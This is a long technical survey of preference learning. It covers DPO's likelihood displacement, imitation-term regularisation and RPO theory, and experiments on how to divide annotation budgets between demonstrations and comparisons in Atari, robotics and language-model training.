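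The example shows an outcome that the loss permits but that training may not reach. If the model stored an independent score for each response, each gradient step would raise a's score, lower b's by the same amount and leave c's unchanged. Once both scores had moved by two points, a would have 95% of the probability and c would have dropped to 3%. The danger arises because a neural network uses the same parameters for every response, so an update based on a and b also changes c's score.

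Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, trained a small network in a setup with four prompts and four possible responses to each, two of which never appeared in the data. DPO failed to suppress some of these unseen responses, while DPO with an imitation term did better. In a more natural case, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, trained the language model Llama 3 8B to pick random integers from a given range, using comparisons that favoured even spreads over uneven ones. They added an NLL loss because the model otherwise tended to produce numbers outside the range. They mention this only in a footnote and don't report how often it happened.

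### Why chosen responses lose probability

By 2024, developers had noticed that DPO often makes the chosen response less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

DPO can make the preferred answer less likely even when training on one prompt with one-token answers. In these experiments, each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. The model went through a round of SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO on a single prompt, and this was repeated for ten prompts. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes", the opposite answer, was among the tokens that gained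 most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went mainly to variants such as lowercase "yes", which is harmless.

The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. It turns the prompt into a hidden vector $h$ and scores each token $z$ by the inner product of $h$ and the token's vector $W_z$. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, which raises or lowers every other token's score depending on how well its vector aligns with that difference. If the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, most of what their vectors share cancels, and the remaining direction may align only weakly with the chosen token's vector.

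Suppose, for instance, that each word's vector has two coordinates, one for how negative the word is and one for how emphatic it is. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.5, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.5, −1), a direction that reduces both emphasis and negativity. Adding this difference to $h$ changes the score of "No" by −0.5, of "Never" by −1.75 and of "Yes" by +0.5. After three such steps, a model that started with 85% on "No", 10% on "Never" and 5% on "Yes" puts 46% on "No" and 54% on "Yes". The probability of "No" relative to "Never" has still increased, as the comparison required.

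Training also changes the token vectors, which pushes up the chosen token's probability. Displacement happens when the movement of $h$ outweighs this effect. Razin and colleagues prove that if $h$ stays fixed and only the token vectors change, the chosen token never loses probability in this one-prompt setting.

For longer answers, they derive a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden vectors over all positions in the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity is

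$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with the groups differing in score. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits separating the two texts didn't predict displacement. Pairs whose rejected response is longer than the chosen one tend to score high, because hidden vectors nearly always have positive inner products and a longer rejected response adds more of these products to the score.

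The same mechanism can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as better. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, much like "No" and "Never", so a reward model ranked them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop, because the training was meant only to increase refusals.

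*Unintentional Unalignment* also shows that, for a single pair, an imitation term with weight $\lambda$ counteracts displacement by adding $\lambda\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\rVert^2$ to the rate at which the chosen response's log-probability changes. This amount is never negative, but if $\lambda$ is small it may not outweigh the downward push. In the refusal experiment, an imitation term prevented the drop, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more. Discarding nearly uninformative comparisons can therefore work better than imitating their chosen responses.

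### When a fall is expected

A drop in the chosen response's probability doesn't by itself mean that training has failed. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that it should happen when the reference model is an SFT model trained on the chosen responses, as the original DPO paper recommends. Their argument rests on an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

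The right-hand side is zero when training starts and negative once the model differs from its reference, so text that the reference model generates must become less probable on average. If SFT has made the reference match the distribution of the chosen responses, they also become less probable on average, because SFT has already made them as probable as it can and almost any later change will make them less probable.

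In their experiment on summarising Reddit posts, the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected summaries fell relative to the reference when SFT came first. Without SFT, the log-probabilities of chosen summaries stayed above their starting level. But SFT can't be the whole cause, since Razin and colleagues also observed displacement in models trained without it.

We also can't tell from the identity where the lost probability goes. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that DPO then shifts it from all the recorded data to extrapolated responses, which could cause overfitting. But if the chosen responses are mediocre, the model can improve only by moving away from them. Suppose c in the three-response example had a true reward of 2. The data would be the same, but the model that splits its probability between a and c would now average 1.5, while the one that copies a would still get 1. Adding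 an imitation term therefore means assuming, perhaps wrongly, that the responses nobody has judged are worse than the chosen ones.

### The case for pessimism

Liu and colleagues give this bet a formal justification, which leads to a method called Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). They imagine an adversary who picks the reward that makes a model look as bad as possible, but who pays a price if that reward disagrees with the recorded comparisons. The developer looks for the model that does best against this adversary:

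$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r}\ \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+\mathcal{L}_R(r)\Big\}$$

The response $y$ comes from the model, and $y_0$ comes from some baseline, such as the chosen responses in the dataset, which is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the usual loss for fitting a reward to comparisons, and $\eta$ sets how much a low score matters relative to a good fit. In the three-response example, the adversary can lower c's reward without worsening the fit, since c appears in no comparison, but lowering a's reward relative to b's would worsen it. A model that writes c half the time therefore does badly against this adversary.

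The problem is hard to solve directly because each candidate model needs its own worst-case reward. The next step is to swap the order, so that the adversary chooses a reward first and the model responds. The two orders give the same value if the set of possible rewards meets certain conditions, even though going second is usually an advantage. Linear reward models can meet these conditions, but neural networks aren't guaranteed to. The KL penalty also ensures that the best response to the adversary's chosen reward solves the original problem.

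With the reward fixed, the model faces the ordinary RLHF objective. To derive the solution stated earlier, write it as

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all responses. Taking logarithms gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_r(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)+\beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting this into the objective yields

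$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r\big)$$

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the optimum, and the best achievable value is $\beta\log Z(x)$.

The adversary is left with $\eta\,\mathbb{E}[\beta\log Z(x)-r(x,y_0)]+\mathcal{L}_R(r)$ to minimise. Writing $r$ in terms of $\pi_r$ once more makes $\log Z$ cancel, and the first part becomes $-\eta\beta\log\pi_r(y_0\mid x)$ plus a constant. The same substitution turns $\mathcal{L}_R$ into the DPO loss. Training the language model as $\pi_r$ directly gives

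$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big]$$

This is DPO with an imitation term of weight $\alpha=\eta\beta$, and the baseline response has become the imitation target.

Liu and colleagues then bound how far the trained model $\hat\pi$ can fall short of any competing model $\pi$. With $J$ for average true reward and $N$ for the number of comparisons, they prove that with high probability

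$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota+4\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]}{4\sqrt N}$$

Rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and $\iota$ grows slowly with the richness of the reward class. $C$ measures how well the comparisons cover the competitor. Each candidate reward has an error in predicting the average reward gap between the competitor's responses and the baseline's, and a typical error on the recorded pairs. $C$ is the largest ratio of the first error to the second over all candidate rewards, and it must be finite.

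The coverage condition applies only to the competitor and the imitation target, so other responses, such as poor ones, can be missing from the data. But if excellent responses are missing, the bound doesn't guarantee matching a model that writes them. The imitation target doesn't have to be good. A mediocre human answer would qualify if judges had often compared it with other responses.

The theorem also suggests how the weight on the imitation term should change with the number of comparisons, $N$. It sets both $\eta$ and $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. The pull of the DPO loss is proportional to $\beta$ and that of the imitation term to $\eta\beta$, so the relative strength of the imitation term is $\eta$. With a hundred times as many comparisons, it should be a tenth as large. However, the bound is too loose to be used to choose a specific value. If rewards range up to $R = 5$, the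 factor $(1+e^R)^2$ alone is about 22,000.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues used RPO to train two models of about seven billion parameters, imitating the chosen responses with $\eta=0.005$. The chosen responses stayed notably more probable than under plain DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, RPO's answers beat DPO's 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other. With 150 test prompts each, neither margin is clearly distinguishable from chance. RPO also scored slightly higher on two public chat benchmarks, for example 7.38 against 7.28 out of 10 on MT-Bench. These results are consistent with the theory but don't strongly support it.

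### When copying takes over

Cho and colleagues object that an NLL loss strong enough to cure displacement will dominate the training. In the gradient of DPO with an imitation term, the coefficient on the chosen response's log-probability is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)+\alpha$$

where $m=\beta\log\rho_w-\beta\log\rho_l$ is the margin by which the model already favours the chosen response. At the start $m$ is zero and $\sigma(-m)$ is one half. With the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the imitation part is then 20 times the preference part. When the margin reaches 1 it is 37 times as large, and it keeps growing, because the preference part fades once the model ranks the pair correctly and the imitation part doesn't.

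To test this in practice, they trained a half-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. With $\alpha=1$, the probability of the chosen responses approached 100%, and the model moved far from its reference. Most objectives would encourage memorisation over that many passes, so the test is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its usual size. In their ordinary training runs, adding the NLL loss improved instruction following and slightly hurt arithmetic.

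The objection is much weaker for small weights. In RPO's notation, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ correspond to $\eta=10$, which is 2,000 times the value Liu and colleagues used. At $\eta=0.005$, the imitation part starts at a hundredth of the preference part and exceeds it only when the margin is above 5.3. But Cho and colleagues also plot the loss for a single pair and find that values of $\alpha$ up to 0.1 do not fix DPO's weakness, so a weight small enough to avoid harm may also provide little benefit.

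Their alternative, Bounded DPO, limits how much the model can lower the loss by suppressing the rejected response. It replaces $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ in the loss with the mixture $\lambda\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Once the rejected response's probability reaches zero, the loss can fall further only if the chosen response's probability rises. For a single pair whose loss falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability, or at least half when $\lambda=0.5$. This protects the chosen response without a separate imitation term, but the loss for one pair still reaches its minimum only when the chosen response has all the probability.

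### What a poor reference costs

The formula for $\pi_r$ shows how much a reference model fitted to poor human examples holds the model back. Suppose there are two answers, the reference gives the better one 1%, and its reward is higher by 1. The odds of the better answer start at 1 to 99, and the optimum multiplies them by $e^{1/\beta}$:

$$\pi_r(\text{better})=\frac{0.01\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.01\,e^{1/\beta}+0.99}$$

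At $\beta=1$ this is 2.7%, and at $\beta=0.1$ it is 99.6%. The two answers become equally likely when $\beta$ is about 0.22. A lower starting probability requires a smaller $\beta$, but only logarithmically:

| Reference probability of the better answer | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

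A developer can also keep $\beta$ at 1 and train in rounds, using each round's result as the next reference. Each round multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e$. If training reaches the optimum each time and the reward stays accurate, the better answer's probability rises to 60% after five rounds and to 99.6% after ten, the same level that one round at $\beta=0.1$ would reach. A poor reference therefore slows improvement but doesn't cap it, unless it gives the better answer zero probability.

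The delay can still be long. If the better answer depends on twenty successive choices, and the reference makes each one correctly half the time, the reference produces that answer with a probability of about one in a million. A learner that trains on its own samples may never come across it. Lowering $\beta$ also makes the result depend more on the learned reward, which increases the risk of overoptimisation.

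A poor imitation target can do more lasting harm. Suppose people always write B, judges prefer A to B 80% of the time, and the reference gives each of them 50%. The developer trains with DPO on the comparisons and adds an imitation term that copies B. If $p$ is the trained model's probability of writing A and $z=\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, the combined loss is lowest where

$$\beta\big(0.8-\sigma(\beta z)\big)=\alpha p$$

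| Weight on copying B ($\alpha$) | Share of A at $\beta=1$ | Share of A at $\beta=0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 79% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 32% |
| 1 | 40% | 4% |

Collecting more data at the same rates would not change these figures. Lowering $\beta$ keeps the model less close to the reference, but it also weakens the DPO gradient, so the same $\alpha$ then has a stronger relative effect towards B. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to get away from a poor reference should therefore lower $\alpha$ at least in proportion. The problem is milder when the imitation target is the chosen response of each pair, because the imitation and DPO terms then both favour that response.

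### One edit as three signals

When someone edits a model's draft, the final text is both a demonstration and the winner of a comparison with the draft, and the amount of editing measures how bad the draft was. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, use such edits to compare SFT, DPO and a learned reward on the same data.

The analysis rests on two assumptions about how users edit a model's drafts. The first is that the probability of a user turning text A into text B, divided by the probability of the reverse edit, equals B's probability divided by A's under the ideal model. This makes the edits behave like Bradley–Terry comparisons. The second is that the user produces the best possible text with probability at least $\gamma$, whatever the draft. SFT trains the model to imitate the edited texts. If $D$ is the distance between the original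 model and the ideal one, the distribution of edited texts is at most $(1-\gamma)D$ from the ideal. Editing therefore removes at least 90% of the distance when $\gamma = 0.9$, but the guarantee is only 10% when $\gamma = 0.1$.

The table gives the number of edits that is enough to come within $\epsilon$ of the ideal model, ignoring constants and the dependence on the required confidence. $M$ is the number of candidate models and $K$ is the number of candidate cost functions, where cost means the expected amount of editing.

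| Method | Edits that suffice | Error that may remain however many edits there are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on the edited text | $\log M/\epsilon^2$ | of order $(1-\gamma)D$ |
| DPO on edited text against draft | $C_{\mathrm{pref}}\log M/(\beta^2s^2\epsilon^2)$ | none |
| Learned cost, then reinforcement learning | $(\log M+C_*^2\,d\,\log K)/\epsilon^2$ | none |

$C_{\mathrm{pref}}$ measures how well the recorded pairs cover the candidate models, and $s$ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest reward gap those models can express. For a gap of 5, $1/s^2$ is over 22,000. $C_*^2$ measures how well the original model covers the ideal one, and $d$ measures the complexity of the cost functions.

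Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT is the best choice when its remaining error is below the target $\epsilon$, and that DPO can need far fewer edits when $C_{\mathrm{pref}}$ is small. A learned cost needs the least data when SFT's remaining error and $C_{\mathrm{pref}}$ are both large, the original model covers the ideal one well, and the cost function is simple. These are upper bounds, so a method may need far less data than its bound. DPO's bound is rarely below SFT's, because $C_{\mathrm{pref}}$ is at least 1 whenever the original model is among the candidates. DPO's advantage is that it can keep improving after SFT has stopped.

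The data requirement in the third row also grows when the reference is poor, through $C_*^2$. This is the average, over the original model's outputs, of the squared ratio between the ideal probability and the original one. In the example with a 1% starting probability, it is about 1.03 if the goal is the optimum at $\beta=1$ and about 99 if the goal is the optimum at $\beta=0.1$. The second goal is a far better model, but that part of its data requirement is nearly a hundred times larger.

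To test the theory, Misra and colleagues had a language model play the user in two tasks, summarising articles and writing emails. A strong user revised each draft to meet all of their preferences, while a weak user's revisions met only some. The researchers didn't test the learned cost. All the trained models then wrote drafts for a strong user and were scored on the amount of editing relative to draft length, so lower scores are better.

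| Training method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO with an imitation term | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, SFT learned much less from weak users' edits, especially on summaries, and DPO did better than SFT on both tasks with these edits. DPO's poor results on summaries may be partly due to a tendency to repeat text until it reached the length limit, which Misra and colleagues could only partly correct by trimming.

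On summaries, combining the two losses worked far better than using either alone. On emails, combining them gave no benefit with strong users, and with weak users it did about as badly as no training, while DPO alone cut the editing by almost a third. Misra and colleagues suspect that they chose the wrong weight for the imitation term, because they selected it by how well the model predicted held-out edits. For weak users, that criterion favours a model that predicts incomplete revisions.

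## Experiments that vary how much of each signal a learner gets

Developers who pay for their data need to know how much another hundred demonstrations would help, and whether spending the same money on comparisons would help more. A few experiments have directly varied the amount of each. The earliest used video games, where the score measures exactly how well an agent plays.

### Atari games with the score hidden

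In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the score. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine plays of each game, and the agent began by imitating those recordings. It then played on its own, and an annotator compared pairs of clips of its play, each about 1.7 seconds long. The agent trained on rewards from a model fitted to these comparisons, and the annotator then compared clips of the newer play. This cycle ran 500 times, for 50 million steps of play in total.

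The full schedule had 6,800 labels. The annotator gave 500 before the main training began and 6,300 during it, at a falling rate. Shorter schedules had half, a quarter or a sixth as many labels. In most runs the annotator was a program that compared clips by their true game score, though some runs used people.

The experiment compared four kinds of training: imitation alone, comparisons alone, both together, and both together with extra automatic labels. For the automatic labels, a program paired clips of the agent's early play with random clips of the expert's and marked the expert's as better. This added 1,000 labels to the first 500 without taking any human time. The table shows approximate scores for eight of the games, using the full schedule and the program as annotator.

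| Game | Expert's average | Comparisons alone | Comparisons, demonstrations and automatic labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
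| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |

Agents that learned from both signals beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, and about a thousand comparisons were enough in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations helped most in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Q*bert and Hero (the game missing from the table). In the first two, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. Points are rare in both games, so in many pairs neither clip contained any, and the annotator had no reason to prefer either. In Q*bert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons outscored agents with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

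A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single recorded game, improved results significantly, and half did about as well as all of them. The expert's recordings of Montezuma's Revenge last about 20 minutes, whereas the full schedule of labels takes about nine hours at 750 labels an hour. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

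The results were different where the agents outplayed the expert. In Enduro, a driving game, every trained agent beat the expert's average score of 641, but those trained without demonstrations did best, and only they scored higher with more labels. The imitation loss kept pulling the other agents back towards the expert's worse driving, because it stayed at full strength and the expert's moves remained in the agents' stored experience throughout training.

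Demonstrations can also do harm through the reward model, as they did in Breakout. High scores depend on tunnelling behind the wall of bricks, which the expert never did, and automatically labelling the expert's clips as better lowered performance. The same labelling helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Private Eye, ordinary comparisons had made the agent much worse than pure imitation, and the automatic labels prevented most of that damage.

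However, a weak expert doesn't always hold an agent back. The expert lost at Pong by eight points on average, yet agents scored 19 with or without the demonstrations. Agents needed very few comparisons to solve Pong, which may be why the poor demonstrations made no difference.

One remedy is to phase out the imitation loss. When Ibarz and colleagues tried this, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The agents were still well behind the expert in those two games, so they lost guidance they needed. Phasing out the loss only after the agent overtakes the expert might avoid this, but it would require a way to tell when that has happened, such as asking judges to compare the agent's play with the expert's.

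Human annotators did about as well as the program in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. They also mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, which mattered little in most games but substantially hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. In games where an agent is least likely to make progress by chance, human comparisons alone may therefore be even less adequate than the table suggests.

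### Mixed feedback for simulated robots

Newer experiments on simulated control tasks give similar results. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, varied the mix of feedback while keeping its total amount roughly constant. Their method, LEOPARD, fits one reward model to all the feedback at once and treats each good demonstration as better than anything the agent does at any point in training. Programs produced both signals, using the true reward with some noise for the comparisons and agents trained on the true reward for the demonstrations.

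The table gives the average final reward over 16 runs, with standard errors. The mixed condition had half as many comparisons and half as many demonstrations as the other two.

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| Demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
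| Half of each | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |

Cliff Walking resembles Montezuma's Revenge. The agent loses a point at every step until it reaches the goal, and a run lasts 250 steps. An average of −252 therefore means that agents trained on comparisons alone almost never reached the goal, even though the comparisons favoured clips closer to it. On the other tasks, the gaps between demonstrations alone and the mixture are mostly within the noise. The mixture was never the worst of the three, so it is a reasonable default when a developer doesn't know whether a task is hard to explore.

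Bad demonstrations, which show what not to do, were less reliable. Combining them with good demonstrations gave the best result on Cliff Walking (883), but on Ant the combination scored 754, far below good demonstrations alone.

The way the signals were combined also made a large difference. Brown and colleagues compared LEOPARD with the more usual method of learning a reward from demonstrations and then adjusting it with comparisons. On Ant, the best version of this sequential method ended with a score of −766, while LEOPARD reached 2,630. They suggest that a reward model can forget what it learned from demonstrations once training moves on to comparisons. The test wasn't quite even, because LEOPARD also used a ranking of the demonstrations, which the sequential method couldn't use.

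LEOPARD assumes that demonstrations are better than the agent's own behavior. That assumption was safe here because the demonstrators had trained on the true reward, but in Enduro it would have been false for most of training.

In *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) varied the number of demonstrations given to simulated robot arms. The robot first made 500 attempts at each task. For each pair of movements, a program then marked as better the one that made more progress along the path of a reference demonstration. These labels served as comparisons for a method closely related to DPO.

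| Demonstrations in the training pool | Lift a cube | Move a can | Place a square nut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 44% | 43% | 39% |
| 0 | 33% | 65% | 51% |
| 40 | 95% | 88% | 57% |
| 120 | 97% | 89% | 72% |

Even the row with no demonstrations involved learning from them, because the starting policy had already learned from expert actions until it succeeded about 40% of the time, and the labels relied on reference demonstrations. The rows differ in how many demonstrations were added to the robot's own attempts in the pool from which the program drew its pairs.

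Even so, the differences are large. The robot got worse at lifting the cube when it learned only from comparisons of its own attempts, but adding 40 demonstrations brought it close to perfect. On nut placement, the hardest of these tasks, it kept improving up to 120 demonstrations. Reducing the number of attempts from 500 to 125 mattered less, lowering success on that task only from 72% to 66%.

Luu and colleagues also applied the method to a much larger pretrained robot model, with five demonstrations and 20 attempts for each of ten tasks. Average success rose from 50.5% to 72.1%. Imitating the demonstrations and the successful attempts reached 64.8%, even with the advantage of a simulator that reported which attempts had succeeded. Neither method learned to put two moka pots on a stove, the one task where all 20 attempts had failed, so five demonstrations were evidently too few to make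 up for the lack of a successful attempt.

### Dividing a budget between SFT and DPO

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports the most systematic experiment on language models. The experiment used more than a thousand training runs to find out how a developer should divide a fixed number of annotated examples between SFT and preference training.

They studied four tasks separately: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school maths problems. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. For each budget, they gave 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples to SFT and the rest to DPO, which always came after SFT. They mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and checked the results with smaller models from the same families and with KTO, another method of preference training.

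With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. As the number of examples grew, the best results came from using a larger share of them for comparisons. How the examples were split could matter more than how many there were. On summarisation, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

Measuring the budget by number of examples favours comparisons in one respect. On the helpfulness task, each demonstration was the best-rated response to its prompt, and each comparison paired the best-rated response with the worst-rated one. A comparison therefore contained a response as good as a demonstration, plus an example of what to avoid. The results at larger budgets show that this extra text is useful after some SFT, but they don't show that a preference judgment alone is more useful than a written answer.

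Maths benefited least from the second stage. Even the best division there was only modestly better than spending everything on SFT.

### The cold-start problem

Comparisons didn't work well without any SFT. Raghavendra and colleagues found that DPO on a pretrained base model improved smaller models little or not at all on any task. Larger models eventually improved at summarising and following instructions, but made only modest gains in maths. Researchers call this the cold-start problem. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT first removed most of the shortfall, raising scores on maths and similar benchmarks by 15 to 20%.

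One test question shows what was missing. A shopper can buy either a pair of boots or two pairs of heels that together cost five dollars less than the boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The training data asked for numbered steps followed by the answer on a line of its own. Four versions of a Llama model responded as follows:

| Training | Response |
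| --- | --- |
| None | States that the boots cost $200, with no working |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Correct format, but subtracts the five dollars and gets $94 |
| 10,000 comparisons | Numbered lines that soon repeat the same false statement |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | Correct format and the correct answer |

The researchers saw the same pattern as in this example when they checked 50 responses by hand. The base model often answered in a word or a phrase even when told to work step by step. DPO alone produced longer responses that looked like attempts at reasoning but often rambled. These responses averaged 568 characters, compared with 457 in the training data and 446 for the model trained with SFT before DPO.

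The comparisons did contain the right format. To create them, Raghavendra and colleagues sampled solutions from a Llama model already trained on 1,000 demonstrations, and GPT-4o scored each solution for format and correctness. In many pairs, both solutions therefore probably followed the format. Unlike SFT, DPO does little to reinforce a feature that both responses share.

The reference model adds to the difficulty when DPO starts from a base model. The base model rarely writes step-by-step solutions, so the penalty for straying from it discourages them. Lowering $\beta$ improved maths scores only slightly. A short round of SFT provides a reference model that already writes in the required format.

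The experiment's limits make it unclear how far the cold-start result generalises. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and DPO and KTO learned from a fixed set of responses. A method that keeps sampling new answers can build on the correct ones the model occasionally produces, which may be why some recipes for reasoning models have worked without SFT. GPT-4o judged the summaries and helpful answers, so those results may reflect its biases.

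### What the examples cost

Treating a demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive is a simplification. Using GPT-4o, Raghavendra and colleagues paid about 0.23 cents for each demonstration, roughly twice the 0.11 cents they paid for each comparison. For human work, they cite estimates of 50 cents to a dollar for a demonstration and 67 cents for a comparison, so the costs are about the same.

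They then recalculated the maths and instruction-following results for cost ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Spending on demonstrations made sense only for small budgets, or when a demonstration was much cheaper than a comparison. At most of the prices they tried, the best plan was to do some SFT first and then spend more heavily on comparisons.

These prices leave out some of the cost of comparisons. The maths pairs, for example, came from a model trained on 1,000 demonstrations, even in the runs counted as using none. Computing costs were negligible. Training on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a processor that rents for $1.75 an hour, while paying people to write that many would cost thousands of dollars.

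The source of the comparisons can matter more than how a budget is divided between demonstrations and comparisons. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested human and model-made comparisons at equal cost. Model-made comparisons achieved high win rates for as little as $200 to $400. Human comparisons matched them on helpfulness only with budgets about a hundred times larger, and didn't match them on summarisation at any budget tested. One widely used set of human comparisons also did substantially worse than another, and standard data cleaning didn't close the gap. A rule for dividing a budget may therefore not carry over from one source of comparisons to another.

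### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

A handful of demonstrations can be more useful than hundreds of comparisons for training a model to write like one particular person. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this called DITTO. It starts with brief SFT on fewer than ten examples of the person's writing. The model then writes its own responses to the same prompts, and DPO trains it to prefer the person's text to its own. As the model improves, it writes new responses, which supply new comparisons without further work from the person. A small share of the training pairs rank the model's later responses above its earlier ones.

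Shaikh and colleagues tested this using seven emails, blog posts or news articles from each of 20 writers. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs sounded more like the writer. DITTO, applied to the 7-billion-parameter Mistral Instruct model, won 72% of its comparisons on the emails and blog posts and 83% on the news articles, against 57% and 74% for SFT. In a second test, 16 people each provided four emails and then judged new ones without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 69% of these comparisons, SFT won 56%, and GPT-4 prompted with the person's emails won 52%.

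To compare the two signals directly, one of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and also judged 500 pairs of Mistral's responses. DPO on the 500 comparisons did not outperform DITTO on the four demonstrations. Comparisons worked better when the responses came from a version of Mistral already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, but 500 still weren't enough to match DITTO. This result rests on one person's taste and a small number of test outputs, so it can't be used to reliably estimate how many comparisons are equivalent to one demonstration.

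The explanation is still convincing. The unadapted model's responses were all unlike the researcher's own writing, so choosing the better of two gave little information about the style they wanted. Sampling again during training was also important, since DITTO's win rate on the emails and blog posts fell from 70% to 57% when it drew all the model's responses at the start.

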